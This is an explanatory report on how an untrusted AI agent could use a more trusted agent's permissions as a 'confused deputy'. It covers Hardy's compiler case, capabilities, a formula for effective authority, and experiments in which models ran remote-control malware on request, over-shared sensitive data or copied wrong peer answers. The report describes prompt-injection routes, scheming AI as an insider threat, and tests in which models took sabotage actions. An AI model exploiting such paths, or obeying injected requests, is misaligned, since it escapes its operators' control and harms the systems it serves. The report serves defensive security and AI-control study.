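# How an untrusted AI could use a trusted AI's permissions: the threat model, the evidence and the defences

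## What does it mean for one AI to exploit another AI's interface?

Many organizations now run several AI systems that take requests from one another. Some are only allowed to read documents or draft text, while others can change software, send email or make payments. If a system with wide permissions carries out a request without checking who sent it and what that sender is allowed to request, a system with few permissions can use it to do things its operators never allowed. Ordinary software has had this weakness for decades. It now also worries people who plan for AI systems that might pursue their own aims, because such a system could gain wide access without stealing a password or breaking out of the environment it runs in.

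### Agents, tools and requests

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which it uses to get information or carry out tasks. The model itself produces only text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds the results back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. If someone asks why a laptop is slow, a chatbot offers advice, whereas an agent can inspect the laptop, find the program that is using too much memory and close it. An agent that books travel might have one tool for looking up flights and another for buying them, and the buying tool needs permissions that the search tool does not.

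Some agents, called orchestrators, split a job into parts and assign them to other agents. To repair a program, for example, an orchestrator might start one sub-agent to find the fault and another to write the tests. Passing a task, with some permissions, from one party to another is called delegation. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with firms in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination of this kind was still rare outside coding. Even without it, agents working for different people in the same firm can interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

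Because of such accidental meetings, the word "interface" needs a broad meaning. An interface is any channel through which one agent or tool takes requests from another, such as a message, a comment, a file, a tool call or a network address. A shared document becomes an interface when an agent reads it and acts on its contents, even if nobody designed it as one.

Language models are prone to follow instructions planted in the text they read, an attack called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The paper compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types a database command into an ordinary form. Engineers fixed that problem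 by making the database treat the form's contents strictly as data. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because it handles both instructions and data as text from which to predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, but this only makes a successful injection less likely.

### Who is asking, and what they may ask for

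Before a system carries out a request, it checks who sent the request (authentication) and whether that sender has permission for it (authorization).

Agents usually authenticate to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. Authentication fails if several agents share one key, because the service that receives it cannot tell them apart, or if a thief copies the key, because the thief can then pass for the agent.

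Authorization can fail even when authentication works. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who legitimately logs in and asks the company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent checks only its own permissions and not the employee's, the employee gets the salaries.

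Delegation makes this harder to catch, because the party that holds the resource may be several steps removed from the person who set the limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user lets an orchestrator read and summarize invoices, and the orchestrator passes work to a finance agent without passing on the "read only" limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It has authenticated its caller correctly, but it cannot detect that an agent earlier in the chain exceeded what the user had allowed.

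Most firms' identity systems do not fit this situation well. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out that the common standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, whereas an agent may act for a user, at the direction of another agent, through a tool that somebody else runs. Even authentication, the simpler half of the problem, remains unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, asks industry what strong authentication for an AI agent would consist of.

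An agent may be able to do far more than its own list of permissions suggests. Its effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through the agents and tools it can trigger. For example, if an agent can only add calendar entries, but an assistant with email access reads that calendar and follows any instructions in it, the first agent can in effect send email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the general point that actions can combine to cause harm even when somebody authorized each one.

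### Trusted and untrusted AI

*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) defines an untrusted model as one assumed, as a precaution, to be pursuing a harmful objective, and a trusted model as one incapable of dangerous adversarial reasoning. "Untrusted" therefore describes a decision about how to handle a model, which may be entirely harmless. The precaution guards against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend. AI control refers to measures meant to keep an AI's use safe even if it has harmful aims.

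The most capable model does the best work, but its capability also makes it harder to rule out that it could plot. An operator may therefore let it write the software and give a trusted model, which is weaker or better understood, the authority to approve that software, hold the credentials or raise an alarm.

This division has a weakness, which is that a trusted model can still be easy to mislead. An operator who calls a model trusted has judged only its aims or its inability to scheme, and a model too weak to scheme may also be too weak to notice that a request is improper. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt or an instruction. An agent will therefore tend to treat a request from another agent as authorised.

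### The threat model

Security engineers use a threat model to describe who attacks what, by which route and with what knowledge. The threat model here has six parts, each shown with an invented example.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An untrusted AI with legitimate but limited access | A coding agent that may edit one project and add items to a shared task list |
| Target | A more trusted model or tool with permissions the attacker lacks | A maintenance agent that may change the company's servers |
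| Channel | An interface that the attacker may use | The task list |
| Missing check | The target does not establish who sent the request, or whether that sender may have it carried out | The maintenance agent treats every item as coming from staff |
| Gain | The use of the target's permissions | A change to the servers |
| Knowledge | What the target can do and where it takes requests | The coding agent has read the team's documentation |

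When an AI gains the use of permissions it was not granted, security engineers call this privilege escalation. They call the target a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to misuse its permissions for a program that lacks them. The risk is greatest when the target has ambient authority, meaning its permissions apply to everything it does, no matter who asked for it.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation more broadly, as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. Under that definition, an agent that deletes a file unnecessarily has escalated, even if it had permission to delete files and no other agent was involved. The definition suits a defender who wants to stop every unnecessary action, though they concede that the minimal set is usually not known in advance. The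 narrower sense works better for this threat model because it requires a second party whose permissions the attacker uses.

Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system's design and tools but cannot alter a model's internals or interfere with the system while it runs. For an AI already working inside an organization, this assumption is cautious and fairly realistic, because such an agent may read code, documentation and other agents' replies as part of its job. The attacker does not need the target's keys, since the target will use them itself.

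Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when adversarial input from outside prompts them to. That assumption doesn't fit the threat model in the table, which allows the untrusted AI to start the attempt itself. Whether real models make such attempts is a factual question that most security research does not address. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had attacked agents experimentally and published their materials. Most of that evidence came from single agents, with much less on complex systems of several agents, though the reviewers caution that this describes their selection and not the whole field.

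### Three neighbouring dangers

An outsider who injects text into an agent exploits much the same weakness. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the user's email agent follows them, gathering sensitive messages and forwarding them to the stranger. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this separately from stealing an agent's credentials and from taking over a sub-agent with too much delegated authority. In all three attacks, the harmful intent comes from a person. Experiments with outside injection still help predict how an agent would respond to another AI, because an agent that obeys a line in a stranger's email will probably obey the same line from an agent it works with. They don't show whether an AI would ever write that line of its own accord.

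An outside attacker also has handicaps that an AI inside the system does not. The outsider has to find a way to get text in front of the agent, while the inside AI has a channel that its operators opened on purpose. The inside AI is also likely to know more about the setup, and it can try more often. Repeated attempts help because a language model's decisions are partly random, so a target that refuses a request once may accept it later. David C expects that an outside attacker will usually need several attempts to get an injection right, and recommends that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. Agents doing legitimate work also produce failed calls, so these are a weaker sign of an attack when they come from an agent inside the system. However, operators have more control over an inside AI, because they can log everything it sends and switch it off.

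Collusion differs from exploitation in that the second party cooperates deliberately. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with Android apps. In one case, an app without permission to see the phone's location gets it through the system's settings app, which has that permission and unwittingly misuses it. In the other, an app that can read email credentials passes them to an app that can reach the internet, so together they do what neither could do alone. A better check inside the settings app would stop the first attack. A similar check would not stop the second, because the app that should perform it is part of the attack. The threat model therefore requires a trusted target, since defences built into the target work only if the target is on the operator's side. Reid and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which an agent launches and configures a new agent to take an action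 that the first agent is not allowed to take itself.

An AI might also break out through a software flaw, such as a bug in the sealed environment where it runs. The flawed software then does something its makers meant to prevent, and a patch restores the barrier. When an AI instead exploits another AI's interface, every component may be working as built. The request travels by a permitted route, and the target uses permissions it holds. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker steers a procurement agent into approving payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did approve the payments. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a missing check could be called a design flaw, and a single incident can involve both kinds of exploit. OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes identity and privilege abuse,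 insecure communication between agents, and unexpected code execution as separate entries in its top ten for agents.

### The comparison with human insiders

The Frontier Model Forum defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to use authorized access to an organization, or understanding of it, to harm its data or systems, whether on purpose or not. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models in government agencies already fit a definition like this. The models have access to restricted networks and are becoming more familiar with how the agencies work. In tests, models have also taken actions, including sabotage, that would do damage in a real deployment, though Pistillo and colleagues add that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to deployment. Many existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes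 for detecting insiders may not cover AI.

The comparison is useful mainly because it suggests remedies. A firm does not let the clerk who requests a payment also approve it. It gives each role only the permissions it needs, and it keeps records. Reid and colleagues think organizations can extend these practices to AI agents without reinventing them.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people, which overstates the likeness. Agents work faster than people can review their actions, the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter them, and their identities can last for only a single task. The most awkward difference is that several agents can be copies of the same model. Separating the clerk from the approver works because two people seldom share the same motive and the same blind spot. Two agents running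 on one model may share both, and a request that misleads one approver is then likely to mislead every other approver that runs on that model.

What an untrusted AI can do as an insider depends on which agents and users it works alongside, and there are three main cases. It may work with cooperating agents that pass one another tasks and comments, as the agents in Google's code repository did. It may share a tool with more privileged users, in which case the target can be an ordinary program with no language model in it. Or it may work under another AI that checks its actions, in which case the permission worth exploiting is the power to approve them.

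## How can a program without permission use one that has it?

The standard example involves no AI. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells it as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also counted how often people used features of the programming language and saved the counts in a statistics file in SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

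SYSX also held the company's billing information. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open that file for writing because the compiler had a licence for the directory, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Each permission was reasonable, since the compiler needed to save its statistics and users needed to choose where their output went. The operating system also applied its rule correctly. Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse SYSX in particular either, since some users might have legitimate access to a file in it. Banning only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody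 would have to update the ban whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concludes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when the engineers added the licence.

The fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify to the operating system which one to apply. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could try to open a file on the user's authority alone. A request for the billing file would then fail. But other programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

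*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the story to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The compiler's normal work also meets these conditions. When a user ran the compiler, it saved its statistics to a file that the user could not change. Tymshare wanted users to cause these writes but not the one in the attack, and the permissions did not record that difference.

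### Authority that nobody selects

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. In such a world, a cleaner running an errand for a visitor could not choose to use only the visitor's access, because every door that opens for the cleaner would also open during the errand.

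Ordinary computers work largely this way. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of a game of solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window and perhaps save a score. The game runs with all of its user's authority, so it could read the user's email without breaking any rule.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build AI agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none of them checked the values in a tool call against a policy before carrying it out. An agent with a refund tool might therefore be able to choose the amount and recipient without approval. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code changed the merchant's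 payout account to one that was not on the approved list. A separate program that checked the account against that list blocked the same call. Developers can add such a check themselves, so the audit doesn't show how many working agents lack one.

### Access-control lists and capabilities

An access-control list is attached to a resource and names everyone who may use it. A program can instead hold a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it.

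Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities differ when programs make requests of one another, even though the two can look equivalent as records of who may use what. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access-control list is one column and a user's set of capabilities is one row. Under access-control lists, the requester passes only a name, and the program that uses the name supplies the permission. With capabilities, the requester passes the name and the permission together.

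That difference removes Hardy's problem. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output file. A user who could not write to the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler. The compiler would not need to inspect file names or know which files were sensitive.

Miller and Shapiro find both approaches in the Unix operating systems. To copy a file with the program "cp", a user gives it two file names. Because "cp" has to open whichever files the user names, it needs access to everything the user can reach. The user can also copy the file with "cat" by having the command shell open both files and pass the open files to it. "cat" then needs access only to those two files, although on an ordinary Unix machine it still runs with access to everything the user can reach.

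Access-control lists remained dominant partly because capabilities were thought to be impossible to withdraw. Miller and colleagues answer that the owner can hand out a capability for a go-between that forwards requests to the resource. If the owner later turns off the go-between, everyone who received access through it loses it, including anyone who got it second-hand. Hardy worried instead that some systems had added capabilities on top of older mechanisms and ended up with the disadvantages of both. Agent developers face that risk because the files and services their agents use mostly rely on lists.

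### What capabilities leave open

A deputy with capabilities can still misuse them. Miller and colleagues describe a program that tries every capability it holds until one allows the action, which recreates the confused deputy problem. To be safe, the program has to keep track of what each capability is for.

Even a careful program that uses the right permission is exposed if an attacker can influence what it does with that permission. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) calls one version of this a value attack. The program with permission, called the deputy, is allowed to write to a protected place, and the attacker supplies what it writes there. SQL injection can work this way, with a web server as the deputy, even though the visitor attacking it never names anything forbidden. In another version, the attacker controls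 only a yes-or-no setting that determines which of two values the deputy writes.

Rajani and colleagues define a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every protected place that interests the attacker, the attacker either cannot affect what ends up there or could have written the same thing directly. They exempt influence that the deputy's programmer deliberately allows, such as a longer source file leading to a larger bill. They then prove that capabilities guarantee that a program meets this definition if trusted code never holds a reference to a protected place the attacker wants to change. They say this restriction makes the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes, because a deputy's job is to hold such references.

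They also propose tracking where each value came from and refusing to write any value from an untrusted source to a protected location. Full tracking stops every attack that fits their definition. It would also block a deputy whose job is to act on untrusted input, unless the programmer exempts that part of the work, and attackers could then exploit the exemption.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when applying capabilities to AI agents. Each grant in the system specifies who holds it, its purpose, which kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go and how many more times the holder may delegate. An agent can only narrow a grant when it delegates, and a program outside the language model checks every action that moves data. When the researchers planted malicious instructions, two openly available models attempted the attacker's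 action in 42 and 44 of 45 tests, and the checking program blocked every attempt. In longer, multi-turn tests, it cut the leakage rate from 0.844 to 0.20.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a checker which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks through an approved destination that outsiders can see. For example, an agent permitted to discuss a secret software flaw in public review comments can reveal the flaw in one of them. Its permission covers the data, the operation and the destination, so only a check on what the comment says would catch the leak.

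### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which are what it can do directly, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice is willing to send Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on which permissions exist and on how Alice behaves.

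The distinction goes back to Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, who separated *de jure* transfer, in which someone acquires the right to read information, from *de facto* transfer, in which someone gets the information without necessarily being able to get the right. They were extending the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph. Its points are active parties, such as users, and passive objects, such as files. An arrow from one point to another carries rights, which can include "read", "write", "take" and "grant". Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out four rules for changing the graph:

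- **Take:** a party with the "take" right over another point can acquire any right that point holds.
- **Grant:** a party with the "grant" right over another point can give it any right the party holds.
- **Create:** a party can add a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a party can delete rights it holds over another point.

Parties connected by "take" or "grant" arrows form an island, and every member can obtain any right that another member holds. The direction of the arrows makes no difference if the parties cooperate. A computer can work out, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a given party could ever acquire a given right. In more general models of access control, no procedure can answer that question for every system.

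These four rules do not fully describe Hardy's case, because the user never gained permission to write to the billing file. Bishop and Snyder's *de facto* rules come closer, since they describe how information can move without any transfer of rights. Under one rule, one party writes to a shared object and another reads it, as with a mailbox. Under another, a go-between reads from one place and writes to a second. An attacker's comment follows a path of this kind when an agent reads it and changes a program accordingly.

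Analysts can estimate authority cautiously by assuming that every party passes on whatever it can. Miller and Shapiro note that this gives a safe upper limit, but often a very loose one, because it ignores programs designed to refuse requests. Including those programs' behaviour gives a tighter limit, if the analyst is right about it.

### Counting effective authority

The same reasoning gives a simple way to count what an AI agent can bring about. Let P(a) be the set of permissions that agent a holds directly. Its effective authority, E(a), is then:

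**E(a) = P(a) ∪ P(b₁) ∪ P(b₂) ∪ …**

The symbol ∪ combines the sets, counting duplicates once. The agents b₁, b₂ and so on are all those that agent a can trigger, directly or through other agents, without an independent check. A check is independent if its result does not depend on how the target agent interprets the request.

An agent needs more than the ability to send messages to be on this list. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separately maps which agents can message one another, who can approve an action and which agents can request it. Being able to message a payment agent doesn't let an agent make payments if every payment needs a valid approval from somebody else.

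In this invented example, a triage agent sorts incoming bug reports and can read posts and comment on them. A repair agent can read and comment too, but it can also change code and read secrets, such as passwords. The table shows the triage agent's effective permissions under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Triage agent's effective permissions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The repair agent ignores the triage agent's comments | Read posts, comment | 2 |
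| The repair agent acts on any comment | Read posts, comment, change code, read secrets | 4 |
| As above, with an independent check on code changes | Read posts, comment, read secrets | 3 |
| As above, with a check on reading secrets too | Read posts, comment | 2 |

One unchecked link doubles the triage agent's effective permissions without changing its permission list, so an administrator who reviewed the list would see two entries in every case. A longer chain adds more permissions. In the second arrangement, if the repair agent could also trigger a release agent that publishes software without a check on the request, the triage agent would have five effective permissions.

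The check might be a person's approval, or a rule that limits each request to what the triage agent could do itself. Either can let useful suggestions through, because the triage agent may still propose a code change for someone else to approve. But the check has to cover every permission that matters, as the third arrangement shows.

The count can understate the danger because permissions combine. The repair agent can read a secret and post comments, so a request might lead it to post the secret where the triage agent, and perhaps the public, can read it. The count can also overstate the danger because it treats the link as fully open, when the repair agent may refuse some requests. Suppose the repair agent wrongly agrees to one improper request in ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, after ten attempts and about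 88% after twenty. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but refusing some requests offers little protection against an agent that can keep asking.

Organizations have few ready-made tools for keeping this number small. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), no widely deployed system can fully ensure that authority stays limited, auditable and revocable when one autonomous agent delegates to another.

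### What language models add

Hardy's compiler always treated the text it received as a file name. The user could choose the file but could not make the compiler send a message or delete an account. A language model agent uses the text to determine what to do, what to do it to and whether the stated reason is good enough. Whoever wrote the text can try to influence all three, within the limits of the agent's tools.

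Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that many older flaws also come from confusing data with commands. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker sends so much data that the computer treats part of it as commands. Such flaws are fixed by keeping data and commands separate, which isn't possible in a language model's prompt. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce both the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do.

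Models vary widely in how easily planted text can manipulate them. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models that read planted text presenting a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%. One flagship model never attempted it, but others often did. Using a better model may therefore reduce the risk considerably, though a 19% average is far too high for an agent that can move money.

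Tymshare's fix, switching hats, would also be less reliable for a language model. It worked for the compiler because the compiler's own code chose which authority to use, and nothing the user typed could change that code. A language model would decide on whose behalf it was acting partly by interpreting the attacker's text. For the same reason, Mellafe Zuvic insists that a list of approved accounts must come from the operators and never, even indirectly, from a model's output.

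### Is it only an old bug with a new name?

The security firm Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem rather than an AI problem. It built a demonstration medical assistant with a tool that fetched any patient's record by number, so one patient could get another's record by asking for it. When the developers told the model to serve only the logged-in patient, it refused the direct request, but an instruction hidden in a document still worked. They then changed the tool to check that the requested record belonged to the logged-in user. The attack failed, even though the model was as easy to mislead as before.

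Researchers who design defences for agents largely agree on the principles. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that none of the individual principles it applies is new, and Tran-Truong and colleagues describe the machinery behind their system as classical.

The medical tool was easy to repair because it only had to check whether the record belonged to the logged-in patient, whatever the request meant. A repair agent that handles bug reports has no equally simple rule. It has to act on what other people and agents write, and whether a proposed change fixes or sabotages the software depends on what the change does. This is another case of the value attack, and checking who sent the report solves only part of the problem. Older deputies limited the problem by accepting only simple inputs, such as a file name or a number, but organizations use language models because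 the models accept requests in ordinary language.

The objection therefore holds where checks are missing, but not for requests that would pass them. Quarkslab itself says that the problem becomes much harder when several agents interact. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that the combination of traits is new: the agents are partly unpredictable, serve several parties, discover new tools as they work and make decisions influenced by untrusted content.

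Even a familiar bug with a clean fix can last a long time. SQL injection appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, according to David C. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt safer defaults.

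## Do AI models carry out requests from other AIs that they would refuse from people?

If no separate program checks a request, the target model's own refusal is the only barrier. Experiments have found that models often obey other agents, even when the request is plainly harmful. The evidence that they obey because the sender is an AI is much weaker. The target's instructions, the wording of the request and the relationship between the agents also seem to affect whether a model obeys.

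### The same malware by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would install malware that let an attacker control the computer remotely. The tests used isolated virtual machines and 18 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each agent could run commands on its machine and was instructed to work "efficiently and securely".

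The malicious command could come from three places. A user could send it directly. The agent could read it as hidden text in a document while answering a harmless question. Or one agent could read such a document and pass the command to a second agent, which decided whether to run it.

In the latest version of the study, 17 of the 18 models ran the malware for a user, 15 after reading a document and all 18 for another agent. Each model received six prompts by each route, and the researchers counted it as vulnerable if any one worked, so the totals don't show the large differences between models. The table shows how many of the six prompts succeeded for some of the models.

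| Model | From the user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

A few of the 18 models carried out requests from another AI that they had refused from a person, but most showed no such pattern. Across the models, about three-quarters of prompts from the user worked, as did about three-fifths of those from a document and about four-fifths of those from another agent. Six models complied more often with another agent than with the user, five complied less often, and seven showed no difference. The big gaps were in the models that resisted users best. Llama 4 refused all six of the user's prompts but ran the malware four times for another agent.

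The first version of the study found a larger gap. It tested 17 models with a single form of the command. Seven ran the malware for the user, nine after reading a document and 14 for another agent, so twice as many models obeyed another agent as obeyed the user. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran the malware for the user but refused to run it for another agent. When the researchers tried more prompts, nearly every model ran the malware at least once by all three routes, and most of the gap disappeared. The later figures are stronger evidence that models are easy to misuse, but they give less support to the claim that models are more lenient with other AIs than with people.

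### Does it matter that the sender is an AI?

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents must explain the difference, because they built the agents in the same way for every route. But the routes also differed in other ways. The second agent's instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which made obeying them part of its job. The wording of the request also differed. The user and document prompts surrounded the command with urgent demands, and some used odd spelling to get past filters. In the study's example of one agent instructing another, the first agent passed on only the command, with no suspicious text around it.

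In the first version, the user also asked the agent to judge whether the text looked malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe, but nobody asked the second agent to make that judgement. A cleaner experiment would keep the agent, its instructions and the command the same, and change only whether the sender appeared to be a person or an AI.

For someone running such agents, the high rate of compliance matters more than these flaws. Sub-agents in real use also have instructions to carry out other agents' requests, and an agent that summarizes a request before forwarding it may remove the signs that would have warned the next agent.

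A further test showed how much the result depends on the target's tools. The researchers gave three models a tool that could only check whether a network address responded. The models still ran the malicious command when it came from a user or a document. When it came from another agent, all three picked out the address they needed and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. The attack worked again when the tool was a program that could start other programs. With the narrow tool, requests from another agent were therefore the safest of the three routes, the opposite of the main result.

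*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a clean comparison, though it studied opinions rather than harmful actions. One copy of a model tried to change another copy's answer to a contentious question or to a comparison between two politicians. The researchers kept the argument the same and varied only what came before it. Telling a model that it was talking to another AI did not by itself increase its trust. The model became easier to persuade after three rounds of friendly conversation, or if its instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration.

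This fits the malware results reasonably well. In those tests, the second agent had more information than the fact that its caller was an AI, because its instructions also described a working relationship in which the caller gave it tasks. If that relationship makes a model less cautious, an untrusted AI on the same team as its target has an advantage over a stranger who sends the target an email.

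Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a trust questionnaire adapted from psychology. The ways of building trust that raised questionnaire scores were not the ones that made models easier to persuade, and in some comparisons the relationship between scores and persuadability was strongly negative. A developer therefore can't find out how easily one agent could mislead another by asking the second how much it trusts the first.

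### Trust and unnecessary disclosure

An agent can also do harm by sharing more information than a legitimate request needs. Suppose a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team's salaries to plan a budget. The agent that holds the personnel records could send a list of names and salaries instead of just the total.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 conversations of this kind between an agent that needed something and an agent that held sensitive information. They wrote 19 scenarios set in an office, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony, and set the second agent's trust in the first at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. For each scenario they defined the minimum information that the task required. They then measured:

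**over-disclosure rate = conversations that revealed more than the minimum ÷ all conversations**

The rate rose with trust for all four models:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Xu and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity to trust by the variance of its three rates, which was 0.078 for Llama and 0.024 for GPT. Trust therefore changed GPT's behaviour much less. At low trust, though, the two models were equally careful, so a test at a single trust level could miss the difference between a model that stays fairly discreet and one that gives nearly everything away once it trusts its partner.

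The researchers chose the trust level, and that setting controlled how strictly the agent refused and how much detail it added, so some of the increase was built in. The results show how large the effect of such a setting can be, which matters to any developer who tells agents to cooperate freely, but they don't show that agents come to trust one another on their own and then reveal too much. The software that connected the agents also affected the rate. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust level, the rate was 0.12 under one framework, 0.26 under another and 0.38 under a third.

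Xu and colleagues report that trust helped agents finish more tasks, a benefit for which developers might accept some extra disclosure. But the success rates they quote for Llama are the same three numbers as its over-disclosure rates, so those figures can't establish a separate benefit.

Over-disclosure also varied with the type of request. It averaged 0.41 for emergencies and other requests outside the agents' normal work, but 0.20 when the requester was obviously impersonating someone. Crude attacks were easier for the agents to notice, so an untrusted AI with a plausible reason for asking might get further than an obvious impostor.

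The researchers tried two remedies. The first divided the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The second added a guardian agent that reviewed what the record-keeping agent was about to say. At high trust, the first remedy cut Llama's rate from 0.71 to 0.38, and the second cut it to 0.36. At low trust, both raised the rate, to 0.15 and 0.09 respectively. The researchers attributed the rise under the first remedy to extra messages between agents, which their strict measure counted as slight exposure even when the messages contained no personal data.

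### Relying on what other agents say

A target may follow a request because it believes a false claim in the request, for example that a manager has approved the change. Whether a model carries out another agent's request can therefore depend on how readily it accepts that agent's claims.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained two small models, each with about three billion parameters, to answer mathematics and programming questions after seeing answers from two other agents. During training, one agent was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers then tested the models when both agents were wrong.

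Accuracy fell sharply when both peers' answers were wrong. On the mathematics questions, one of the models, Qwen 2.5-3B, scored 73% when one of the two answers was right and 5.4% when both were wrong. The same model scored 64.9% when trained without seeing other agents' answers, so it could have solved most of the questions alone, but it gave up correct answers to agree with its peers. When the peers also showed their reasoning and both were wrong, it scored 48.7%, which was still worse than working alone.

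The models also made little use of the peers' records. Before each question, they saw five earlier rounds that showed which agent had been reliable. When the researchers swapped the two agents' roles, so that the reliable one gave the wrong answer, accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The models seem to have judged the answers largely without regard to who gave them.

This training encouraged copying, because one of the two answers was always correct. The models were also far smaller than those that companies use for demanding work. The severity of the collapse may not carry over to larger models or different training. But real systems can create the same incentive. If the other agents it works with are nearly always right, training an agent to finish tasks quickly may also teach it to stop checking their work.

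Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy by making the model assess its peers' past reliability before it saw the new question. This helps against a peer that is often mistaken. It would help less against an AI that behaved well until it had a reason not to, because its past behaviour would make it look reliable.

### Live agents and requests from non-owners

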